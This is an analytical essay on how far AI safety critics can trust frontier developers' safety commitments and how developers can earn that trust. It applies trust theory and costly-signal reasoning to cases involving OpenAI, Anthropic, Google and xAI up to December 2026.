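# Trust and distrust between AI developers and their safety critics

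## What trust means between AI developers and safety critics

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI models. Several of their leaders have said that the technology could lead to human extinction. Except where a few recent laws apply, these developers still decide for themselves which tests to run before releasing a model, what results would stop the release and how much to publish. Safety critics are outsiders, and some former insiders, who publicly fault how developers handle AI's dangers. Much of the argument between the two groups is more about honesty than engineering, as each side questions whether the other means what it says.

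### What each side needs from the other

A critic who wants to know whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen needs access to it, preferably before release and with its refusals switched off. Only the developer can grant that access. Critics without it need the developer to disclose test results, incident reports, and the reasoning behind decisions to release. Much of what developers say about safety is about models that nobody has built yet. Critics can't check promises about those models and have to wait to see whether the developer keeps them.

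Developers also need things from critics, starting with credibility. A developer profits if people believe its models are safe, so its own assurances are weak evidence. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) cites Yale studies from the 1950s in which a speaker's credibility depended on expertise and on whether the speaker had a motive to lie. An outside tester usually has less of a motive. Developers also recruit from the circles in which critics write, so a bad reputation there probably makes it harder to hire some of the researchers they most want. Finally, critics sometimes spot mistakes while they are still easy to fix, including some that employees missed or were reluctant to raise.

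Critics depend on developers more than developers depend on them. A developer can train and sell a model without any critic's approval, but a critic whom every developer shuts out can work only from public documents and public models.

### The kinds of critic

"Critics" covers people in very different positions. Evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour, often by agreement with the developer. They see more than most outsiders do, but could lose that access if their relationship with the developer worsens. Watchdog groups work mainly from the public record, so they need developers to disclose information. The Midas Project, for instance, tracks changes to developers' published policies and can report any that were made without an announcement.

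Campaign groups such as PauseAI want developers to stop building more powerful systems, at least for now. They ask for little access, and even a developer that keeps all its promises will not satisfy them, because they object to the work itself. Forum writers argue at length on sites such as LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers, including some who work for developers, read and reply. Their influence depends on how good their arguments are and who reads them. Departing staff know things the other critics can only guess at, but they may also have signed confidentiality agreements, hold shares in the company or carry a grievance, and readers have to weigh this along with what they say.

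People move between these positions. A researcher can leave a developer, post about it on a forum and join an evaluator within a year, so the label describes what someone is doing at the time.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Most organisational researchers start from the definition by Mayer and colleagues, who describe trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, and accepts the risk whether or not it can monitor or control the other.

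Neither cooperation nor predictability is enough to establish trust. Two parties can cooperate without trusting each other if a third party will punish cheating, so reporting incidents to avoid a legal fine doesn't show that a developer trusts anyone. Mayer and colleagues describe a predictable boss who always "shoots the messenger." Employees know how the boss will react, so they keep bad news to themselves. A developer that ships on schedule whatever its tests show would be predictable in the same unhelpful way.

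Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the other party that make trust in that party well placed. Mayer and colleagues reduce a long list of candidate qualities to three.

- Ability is competence within a particular domain. Can the developer's security team actually stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model? A company can be superb at training models and poor at guarding them.
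- Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting party, apart from any profit in it. Suppose a developer finds a flaw that puts users at risk but that no outsider would ever trace to it. A benevolent developer delays the product and fixes the flaw anyway.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. A developer that has said it will finish a set of dangerous-capability tests before each release, and then does so when a rival is about to launch first, shows integrity.

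A developer or critic can have one of these three qualities without the others. A developer might mean well but lack the skill, or have the skill and break its word. One critic may care deeply about the public but misread a technical report, while another may understand the report but leave out the paragraph that contradicts their account.

Mayer and colleagues include the clause about acceptable principles so that a firm devoted to profit at any cost doesn't count as having integrity merely because it is consistent. But the clause also makes integrity depend partly on who is judging. Some developers hold that careful companies should build powerful AI because careless ones otherwise will. A campaigner for a halt who rejects that principle can deny that such a developer has integrity, even if its words and deeds match perfectly. Many disputes that seem to be about honesty may really be about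 which principles are acceptable.

Mayer and colleagues also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when the trusting party has only reputation and observation to rely on, and that benevolence matters more as the two sides deal with each other directly. If that is right, a watchdog reading policy documents and an evaluator who talks to a developer's engineers every week will judge the same company on different evidence, and could reach different verdicts even if both are careful. People also differ in how readily they trust a party they know nothing about.

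These were proposals when Mayer and colleagues published them. *Models of Interpersonal Trust* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) reports a later meta-analysis in which perceived trustworthiness, judged on the three qualities, and the general disposition to trust both contributed to the level of trust. A larger difficulty is that the model describes one individual's trust in another, whereas a company has thousands of employees, a board that can change and executives who leave. The philosopher Katherine Hawley came to doubt that groups are proper objects of trust rather than reliance. It is safest to ask who inside the company made a commitment and who can now break it.

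### Why distrust is more than missing trust

Distrust is an expectation that the other party will fail or harm you, so someone who has never heard of a developer neither trusts nor distrusts it. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust*, built a theory on the difference between a lack of trust and distrust. They treat trust and distrust as separate scales that can both be high in one relationship. They describe low trust as hesitancy and a lack of hope, and high distrust as fear and vigilance.

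The 2006 review illustrates high trust and low distrust with a farm stand. The farmer leaves vegetables by the road and trusts passers-by to pay for what they take, but locks the cash box and bolts it to the stand. The review's example of high trust and high distrust is Italian political journalists, who need trusting relations with politicians to learn anything but also check what the politicians tell them. An evaluator is often in a similar position. It may trust a developer's engineers to set up a test properly but distrust the company's account of the results.

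Researchers haven't settled whether trust and distrust need separate scales. Much of the older work treats them as opposite ends of one scale, and some questionnaires measure trust partly by asking about distrust and reversing the score. Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki reviewed the field in *Revisiting the Foundations of Organizational Distrust* (2017) and found that the evidence on distrust in organisations "lacks coherence", partly because researchers define distrust in so many ways. The more modest claim, that a person can neither trust nor distrust someone, is secure enough. The philosopher Jason D'Cruz notes in *Trust and Distrust* (2020) that most philosophers accept this middle state. He adds that nobody can both trust and distrust the same person in the same matter. The farm stand fits this well enough, since the farmer's trust and distrust are about different things.

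On Hawley's 2014 account, trusting people to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. She imagines two armed strangers meeting in a lawless desert. If one shot the other, it would be vicious but not untrustworthy, because neither had promised to spare the other.

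Jonathan Tallant found a gap in this account. In *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (2017), he describes a shopper who knows that an online retailer will keep its promise to deliver by Christmas, but buys from a local shop because she likes to support local business. She doesn't rely on the retailer's promise, but she doesn't distrust the retailer. Tallant adds that, to count as distrust, the failure to rely must come from doubts about whether the other party can be relied on. The amended account gives sensible answers for AI. A critic who declines a developer's offer of access because she expects the developer to suppress her findings is showing distrust, while one who declines because she has no time is not.

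Hawley's view is awkward for developers because one that publishes detailed safety commitments gives critics a basis for distrust, while a rival that promises nothing can't be distrusted on that basis, however recklessly it behaves. Critics can reply that Hawley allows commitments to be implicit or to come with a role, and that a company building something it calls dangerous has arguably already taken one on. The strength of this reply depends on how specific an implicit commitment can be. It might plausibly require a company to test before release, but hardly to run nine particular tests by March.

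### The aim is well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks people should aim to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, rather than simply to trust more. In a talk transcribed by VoiceTube, she calls having more trust "a stupid aim" and points to the savers who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and gave him their money. She repeats the point in *What ought we do?*, a Holberg Prize interview, where she describes trust as a response and says trustworthiness matters more.

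By that standard, a developer hasn't necessarily achieved anything when its critics go quiet. Misplaced trust doesn't help the people who hold it, though *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a Gresham College lecture, points out that it can be quite valuable to anyone trying to dupe them. Checking can't remove the need for trust altogether. All guarantees are incomplete, so even elaborate measures to make people keep agreements depend on trusting somebody, according to a lecture reproduced by the University of Cambridge. With an outside audit of a developer, part of the question becomes whether to trust the auditor.

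### Bad faith and error

Critics who accuse a developer of bad faith are saying that it told people one thing while knowingly intending another, whereas critics who accuse it of error accept that it meant what it said but think it got something wrong.

A developer might announce that it has completed its safety tests before a launch when one test is still running. The person who wrote the announcement may have misread a spreadsheet, or an executive may have known and approved the wording anyway. The two cases look the same from outside. A critic can establish the error by comparing the statement with the facts, but establishing bad faith also requires evidence of what the speaker knew or intended at the time. Many broken promises could also be explained by a developer that meant the promise but later gave way under pressure or changed its mind. Either may deserve severe criticism, but neither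 is bad faith unless the developer hid what it was doing. Critics can also act in bad faith, for example by repeating a claim they know to be false because it brings in donations.

Error can justify distrust too. The philosopher Trudy Govier lists incompetence among the grounds for distrust, along with lying and breaking promises. D'Cruz observes that doubts about someone's competence can stay within one domain, so you might distrust them with your wiring but not your plumbing, whereas doubts about their goodwill tend to extend to most dealings with them. A developer that botched one test may still be a good source on its other tests. If it lied about that test, everything else it has published needs checking, and its denials are weak evidence because a liar would also deny lying.

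Hawley notes that someone who has wrongly distrusted another person owes them remorse and an apology, while someone who has only misjudged another's reliability does not. This applies to a critic who calls a developer's honest mistake a lie, and to a developer that dismisses an honest critic as paid by a competitor.

### Two ways that distrust can sustain itself

Suppose a developer publishes a frank report about a model that misbehaved in testing, and critics cite it as proof of recklessness. The staff who argued for publication lose the next internal argument, and the following report is shorter and vaguer. The critics' distrust is self-fulfilling, meaning that it causes the untrustworthy conduct they expected, in this case concealment. D'Cruz describes how this might work in individuals: people who believe that nothing they do will earn trust have less reason to try, and fewer chances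 to come to see themselves as trustworthy. The point about self-image applies to a company's staff rather than to the company itself.

Now suppose the developer keeps publishing frank reports, but the critics read each one as public relations. This kind of distrust is self-confirming because the people who hold it avoid the evidence against it or explain it away. Developers do this too. A developer that never briefs a critic because it expects a leak will never find out that the critic would have kept the secret.

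Writers on trust often treat self-fulfilling and self-confirming distrust as the same thing. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie describe a 1958 study by Lloyd Strickland in which managers who watched their subordinates closely learned little about whether those subordinates were trustworthy, since people who are being watched have little choice but to behave. Lewicki and his colleagues call the resulting distrust a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the closely watched subordinates were no less trustworthy than the others, so by the distinction drawn here the distrust was self-confirming. If distrust has made a developer more secretive, critics who now call it secretive are right, and better evidence will only confirm their view. If the distrust is merely self-confirming, the critics may have been wrong all along, and better evidence could correct them if they were willing to look at it.

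### From 2015 to December 2026

In December 2015 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI added a profit-making arm in 2019. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. That September Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how it would manage catastrophic risk as its models grow more capable. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but he returned within days. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future superintelligent systems, resigned and publicly criticised its safety culture.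 That month journalists also revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage it. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. Early in 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, and some critics called the change a broken promise. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, an outside assessor, would have access much like an employee's. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Reuters reported that on 3 December the White House said six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

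## Judging whether a developer's word can be relied on

Most of the disputes in that history are about whether a developer did what it said it would do. Following five steps in order settles more of them than one might expect.

1. Find the exact words and their date. News reports and forum posts tend to drop conditions, and developers edit their own web pages, so an archived copy is best.
2. Decide whether the words state a forecast, an intention or a commitment.
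3. Note the escape clauses, including who gets to decide whether a condition holds.
4. Check what the developer did, if possible from evidence that the developer doesn't control.
5. Compare it with other developers. One that publishes a lot gives critics more to find fault with, and a fault that all developers share is no reason to prefer one over another.

The second step causes the most trouble. A forecast is what the speaker expects to happen, and if it fails, the speaker was mistaken. An intention is a current plan, which the speaker can honestly drop, though anyone relying on it would want to know. A commitment invites others to rely on it, so the speaker owes them a justification for dropping it, even when circumstances have changed.

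OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains a forecast, a statement of intent and a commitment. It announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI forecast that such systems could arrive within the decade, said it intended to share more of its research plans later, and committed a fifth of its computing power to the problem. Its goal of solving the problem within four years was not very firm, since it added that it might not succeed.

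KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes a November 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This short promise contains an escape clause, because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. An outsider could show that the evidence had turned against their belief, but could hardly show that they had stopped holding it.

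### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. ("Compute" means the chips, and time on them, used to train and run models.) People who repeat the promise often leave out its limits. The 20% applied only to compute OpenAI had already secured, not to anything it bought later. OpenAI had until July 2027 to use it. The compute was for the problem as a whole, and although the new Superalignment team was the main bet, OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute.

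OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, drew on half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said it had never received anything close to the promised share, and that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute. The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Several said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, while one said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

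According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026 found that the team got about 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

Whether that broke the promise depends partly on the schedule, which nobody had set. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the 20% meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. At an even 5% a year, OpenAI should have supplied a little over 4% by the time it closed the team after ten months. 1–2% falls well short of that, but it matches the schedule that left the bulk for the fourth year.

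That reading would be a better defence if OpenAI had kept the team. After disbanding it, the company would have had to deliver nearly all of the promised compute through other groups. It could have answered the charge by publishing the total compute that all its teams had used for superintelligence alignment. The promise also became easier to keep as OpenAI bought more chips, because a fifth of the July 2023 stock was a shrinking share of the total. The evidence that OpenAI kept the team short of compute is good, though it comes mostly from anonymous people, some of whom feared losing their jobs or shares. OpenAI probably also failed to devote the promised 20% to the problem, but this is unproven. Neither finding shows whether OpenAI meant the promise when it made it.

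### Late safety reports from Google and xAI

Developers usually publish a system card or model card with each major model, describing its abilities, limits and safety tests. In the 2023 White House commitments, Google and others promised to publish such reports for significant new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Google and xAI promised to be open about how they assess severe risks, except where openness would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. Neither text set a deadline.

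Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and within days people could use it for free. Google described the release as experimental and said a card would follow. It published one on 16 April, but critics found the six-page document thin. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was honouring the commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers.

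Google can reasonably argue that it kept to the wording of its commitment, since it published a report and had never said when it would. But the public needs a safety report most when a model comes out, and calling the model "experimental" is a weak excuse for delay once anyone with an account can use it. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. It is too strong to say that Google broke its promise, but critics can defend the claim that it published the report too late to serve its purpose.

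xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a system card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it in public. They worked for competitors, which was a reason to check what they said, but anyone could check it by looking for the document. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. That may be true, but without published results outsiders had only his word for it. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the release. It had already missed its own May deadline for finishing its safety policy.

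xAI had promised less than Google, since it never signed the 2023 White House commitments, and it took about twice as long to publish. A critic who counted only broken promises would be comparatively kind to xAI, which is the awkward consequence of Hawley's view of distrust again. It helps to ask two questions about each developer: did it keep its word, and was its word worth much to begin with?

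### Scoring many companies at once

Individual cases attract attention because they went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often developers keep their promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the eight White House commitments. The team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on their original wording, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two authors separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

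The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, and Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, took the top six places.

A zero in this study means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. It doesn't mean that the company broke its word, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. This matters most for the worst result, on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eleven companies scored zero on this, but a company could guard its weights well without publishing how. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could weaken it, but they argue that each security indicator was publicly met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more.

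Their paper gives two averages for weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, and only the lower one can be right. The 16 companies were scored on three indicators, so 48 points were available. Eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored all three points, so the total was at most 10 points, or 20.8%.

High scores need the same care. Watermarking, which helps people recognise AI-made images and sound, had the best average, at 92.2%, partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically. Companies also got credit for any real step towards a commitment, even if they did other things that worked against it. Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The commitments were also narrow. The July 2023 version covered only models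 more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that released only weaker models could argue that it had promised nothing about them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates companies' safety practices, regardless of what they have promised. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June and the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the published grade is the average. The institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) provides a comparison from seven months earlier.

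| Developer | Wang and colleagues: indicators met by end of 2024 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 76.7% | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 66.7% | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | not a signatory | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |

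OpenAI's drop from C+ to C amounts to only 0.03 of a point, while xAI's fall is much larger. The institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed on a C or were widely split. The institute is also a critic itself. It organised the 2023 letter that called for a pause, and the panel includes the founder of a campaign group. These facts don't make the grades wrong, but a developer could reasonably say that a different panel would have set a different standard.

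The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to danger thresholds. In some cases, including Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, the pledge now depended on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a replacement. Because four rivals loosened the same kind of promise, competition is a more likely explanation than a flaw peculiar to one company's leaders. This is also a reason to rely less on any developer's promise to pause alone, however sincere the people who made it.

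### The belief that Anthropic would not push the frontier

Some promises exist mainly in people's memories. By early 2024, some people in AI safety circles believed Anthropic had promised not to push the capability frontier, meaning it would not release models more capable than the best already available. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly came away from a conversation with Amodei believing this was a commitment. Another person, who spoke with Amodei at length in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would build leading models for its research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to move first.

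For a while Anthropic's conduct fitted the story. Claude 2, released in 2023, was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. In March 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3 and advertised its largest version as ahead of its peers on most common tests. People who had heard of the promise accused the company of breaking it. Others, who had dealt with Anthropic's senior staff for years, said they had heard little or nothing of any such promise.

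The public record contains no such commitment. The closest thing to one is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), where the company explained that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It added that it had finished training the first Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. The company said it had begun releasing Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

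These passages don't state a rule, though a sympathetic reader could easily infer one. The sentence about publishing concerns research papers and is qualified by "generally", and the passage about Claude describes a decision Anthropic had already made. The same document warned that too much caution would leave careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It also said Anthropic planned to make commitments that outsiders could check, under which it would develop models beyond certain capability levels only if it could meet safety standards. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which followed six months later, tied Anthropic's decisions to how dangerous a model was and set no rule about staying behind competitors.

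The remaining evidence is people's recollections of private conversations. One employee who had studied the company's strategy before joining remembered something much looser, roughly that the company would think carefully about when to release and would advance capabilities for the sake of safety research. The recollections don't settle whether Amodei described an intention that his listeners took for a commitment, made a real commitment and later changed his mind, or chose words that would reassure an investor without binding the company.

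Even on the kindest reading, Anthropic deserves some criticism. The belief probably helped it with investors and recruits who worried about an AI race, and months after the Claude 3 launch critics were still complaining that the company hadn't publicly clarified the matter. A developer that knows people are relying on a promise it never made can correct them in a paragraph. Investors and job applicants can also protect themselves by asking for spoken assurances in writing before acting on them. If the reply is vague, the assurance was probably a statement of intention rather than a promise.

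### When a costly act is evidence

Any developer can say it cares about safety, whether or not it does. An action is stronger evidence that it cares if an insincere developer would have found the sacrifice too great. The economist Michael Spence worked out this reasoning for job seekers in 1973. In his model, a degree can be evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able students find it easier to finish than less able ones do.

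Such an act is a costly signal, and it sorts the sincere from the insincere when it meets the separating condition:

cost to a sincere party < value of being believed < cost to an insincere party

An act is evidence of sincerity when being believed is worth more than a sincere party gives up by acting, but less than an insincere party would give up by copying it. A large sacrifice isn't enough, because if both parties would give up the same amount, either both will act or neither will.

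Suppose a developer could delay a model by six weeks, losing $700 million in sales. A sincere developer would use the time for safety work that it values at $400 million, so the delay would have a net cost of $300 million. An insincere developer places no value on that work, so its net cost would be the full $700 million. If being believed is worth $500 million to either developer, through easier hiring and more loyal customers, only the sincere one will delay. The table compares this case with three in which the delay fails as a signal of sincerity. All the figures are invented.

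| Case ($ million) | Cost if sincere | Value of being believed | Cost if insincere | Who delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 300 | 500 | 700 | Only the sincere developer |
| A share offering is coming | 300 | 900 | 700 | Both |
| Few people care about safety | 300 | 200 | 700 | Neither |
| New chips are late, so the delay loses only 100 in sales | −300 | 500 | 100 | Both |

In the second case, the delay costs the same as before, but the reward for looking responsible is now large enough that an insincere developer will delay too. In the fourth, the developer would have had to wait anyway. A sincere developer even comes out ahead, since it gets safety work it values at $400 million for $100 million in lost sales. In the third case, a sincere developer may see no point in a gesture that nobody will reward, so inaction is not strong evidence of insincerity.

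Outsiders rarely know these numbers, so they have to think in probabilities. Suppose a critic thinks a sincere developer would delay nine times out of ten and an insincere one three times out of ten. If she began with a 50% belief that the developer was sincere, the delay should raise it to 75% (0.45 divided by 0.45 + 0.15). If she began at 20%, it should rise to about 43%, so a fairly distrustful critic can take the signal seriously and still think the developer is more likely insincere than not. If she thinks both kinds of developer would delay equally often, the delay shouldn't change her belief.

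### Anthropic's refusal and its delays

Anthropic has recently done several expensive things in the name of safety, and Amodei has listed such actions in reply to a critic. Some are much stronger evidence than others that the company's word can be relied on.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon, which was already using Claude, insisted on terms that would let it use the model without Anthropic's restrictions. Anthropic refused to drop two of them, the bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September.

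The contract was worth up to $200 million. The designation put far more at risk because it could drive away other companies that work for the military, and officials had threatened it before Anthropic gave its answer. A developer that didn't care about the two limits could have avoided all this by signing. The refusal won Anthropic admirers among researchers and the public, so it wasn't a pure loss. It is still the best of these signals, because an opponent imposed the penalty in public and Anthropic couldn't control its size. It is evidence that the company will accept losses to keep those two limits, and weaker evidence about anything else. The Future of Life Institute noted the limits, but its reviewers still faulted Anthropic for "questionable military engagements".

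Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos models is harder to interpret. In April 2026 the company announced a model called Mythos that, by its account, could find thousands of unknown security holes in every major operating system and browser. It judged the model too dangerous for general release and gave access to around forty organisations. The essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, whose title summarises the cynical interpretation, connects this to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold the full version of GPT-2 and release the model in stages. Amodei had led the research team that built GPT-2, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, argued publicly for holding it back.

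Anthropic gave up sales by restricting its Mythos model. That decision may have been entirely right, but it reveals little about the company's motives, because an insincere developer might well have done the same. Releasing a tool that helped criminals break into hospital computer systems would have brought lawsuits and probably regulation. Calling a model "too dangerous to release" is also a striking advertisement for its power, and a developer short of chips would have had little capacity to sell anyway.

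The newest case is the training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted the time to protect its model weights against theft and to make its models' behaviour more reliable. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said no incident had forced the decision. He called six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

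Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds details that help show how much Anthropic gave up. Smaller research projects continued during the delay. Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models that fell short of its standards, and had limited its own staff's use of another. It would try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model to help build a more powerful one, while Amodei asked for a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Competition explains much of this apparently hypocritical gap. A developer that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, but a law would make them all wait.

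One objection to treating any of this as evidence is that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Its stock market debut on 19 November raised $81 billion, the largest offering on record, according to KTVU. If a reputation for responsibility raised the price by just 1%, it was worth about $810 million to the company, four times the most that the Pentagon contract could have paid. This is the situation in the second row of the table, where an insincere developer would act the same way.

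The objection has some force against the decision on Mythos, which came seven months before the offering and cost an unknown amount. It has less force against the Pentagon refusal, since a quarrel with the government could have frightened off customers before the sale of shares. It also doesn't fit the timing of the training delay, which Anthropic announced 11 days after its stock market debut. A critic can answer that training had been due to start in November, so Anthropic may have decided on the delay before the offering. The critic can add that a listed company still benefits from a good reputation when it uses shares to recruit staff or sells more of them. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reported the stock up 8% at $99 as news of the delay came out. Many things affect one day's price, but the rise doesn't support the idea that investors saw the delay as a serious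 sacrifice.

OpenAI deserves the same scrutiny. In September 2026 it halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its researchers raised safety concerns. The halt also set it back against its competitors. But a model that doesn't follow instructions is bad for business, so a developer that cared about safety only for the sake of sales might have done the same.

The biggest weakness of the training delay as a signal is that outsiders never saw the original schedule, so they can't tell whether Anthropic would have been ready in November or whether it had idle chips. Some of this can still become public. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. But the company decides what counts as satisfactory, so starting on time will prove little by itself. An account of what standard Anthropic set and how it met it,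 confirmed by METR's assessors, would be stronger evidence than the announcement was.

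## Telling bad faith from error, pressure and a changed mind

When a developer drops a commitment, the people who relied on it want to know whether the developer meant what it said. It may have lied, given way under pressure or found its own plan unworkable. Outsiders usually have to choose between these explanations without having seen the meetings that led to the decision, and they tend to get it wrong.

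### Seeing intent that isn't there

In his 1994 paper *The Sinister Attribution Error*, the organisational psychologist Roderick Kramer named the mistake of reading hostile or deceitful intent into conduct that has a more ordinary explanation. An evaluator whose email goes unanswered for two weeks might conclude that the developer is hiding something, when the engineer who should have replied has changed teams.

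Kramer argued that three conditions encourage the error: standing out from the people around you, feeling judged by others, and not knowing where you stand with them. People in that position become watchful, then go over what they notice again and again. In one experiment, participants who had time to dwell on other people's motives grew more suspicious of those people. Kramer also asked doctoral students and their advisers about their relationships. The students, who depended on their advisers much more than the reverse, recalled more incidents relevant to trust and spent more time thinking about them.

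Safety critics often meet these conditions. They depend on developers, argue in public and rarely know how seriously a company takes them. On a forum, hundreds of people also have time to dwell on one sentence by one employee. Developers can make the same error about critics. A company under public attack may mistake a routine question for part of a campaign.

Kramer worked largely with students, and it is easier to measure how suspicious people are than whether their suspicions are true. To call a suspicion an error, someone has to know what the other party intended, and people outside a developer usually don't know that. His work is a good reason to list other explanations before concluding that a developer or critic is being deceitful, but it gives little reason to dismiss a critic as paranoid. In *When Paranoia Makes Sense* (2002), Kramer argued that moderate suspicion is sensible where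 the danger is real.

### Excusing too much

The opposite mistake, believing someone who is lying, is at least as common. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many lie-detection experiments in 2006 and found that people judged correctly 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, so they leaned towards belief. Most of those experiments involved strangers telling lies of little consequence, so the figures don't apply directly to corporate statements. But the tendency to believe a developer is probably stronger in someone who works for it, owns its shares or hopes to join it.

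Companies explain incidents one at a time, which also makes it easy to excuse too much. Each explanation may be reasonable, but a person who accepts ten of them over three years, each on its merits, may never ask how likely it is that all ten are true.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The dispute over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a good case to practise on, because every version of the policy is public. Version 1.0 of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter rules for securing and releasing models at each higher level. It placed Anthropic's models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

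Anthropic would test for warning signs every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more chips. If a model came close to the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were. It put the general rule in bold type: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

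Anthropic could imagine loosening the rules substantially, after consulting governments, in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. But it wrote in a footnote about measuring risk that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that wouldn't make it acceptable for its own models to do so.

Anthropic could change the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. It expected most changes to be incremental. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's call for such policies, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting its protocols "unilaterally" and called the pause perhaps their most notable aspect.

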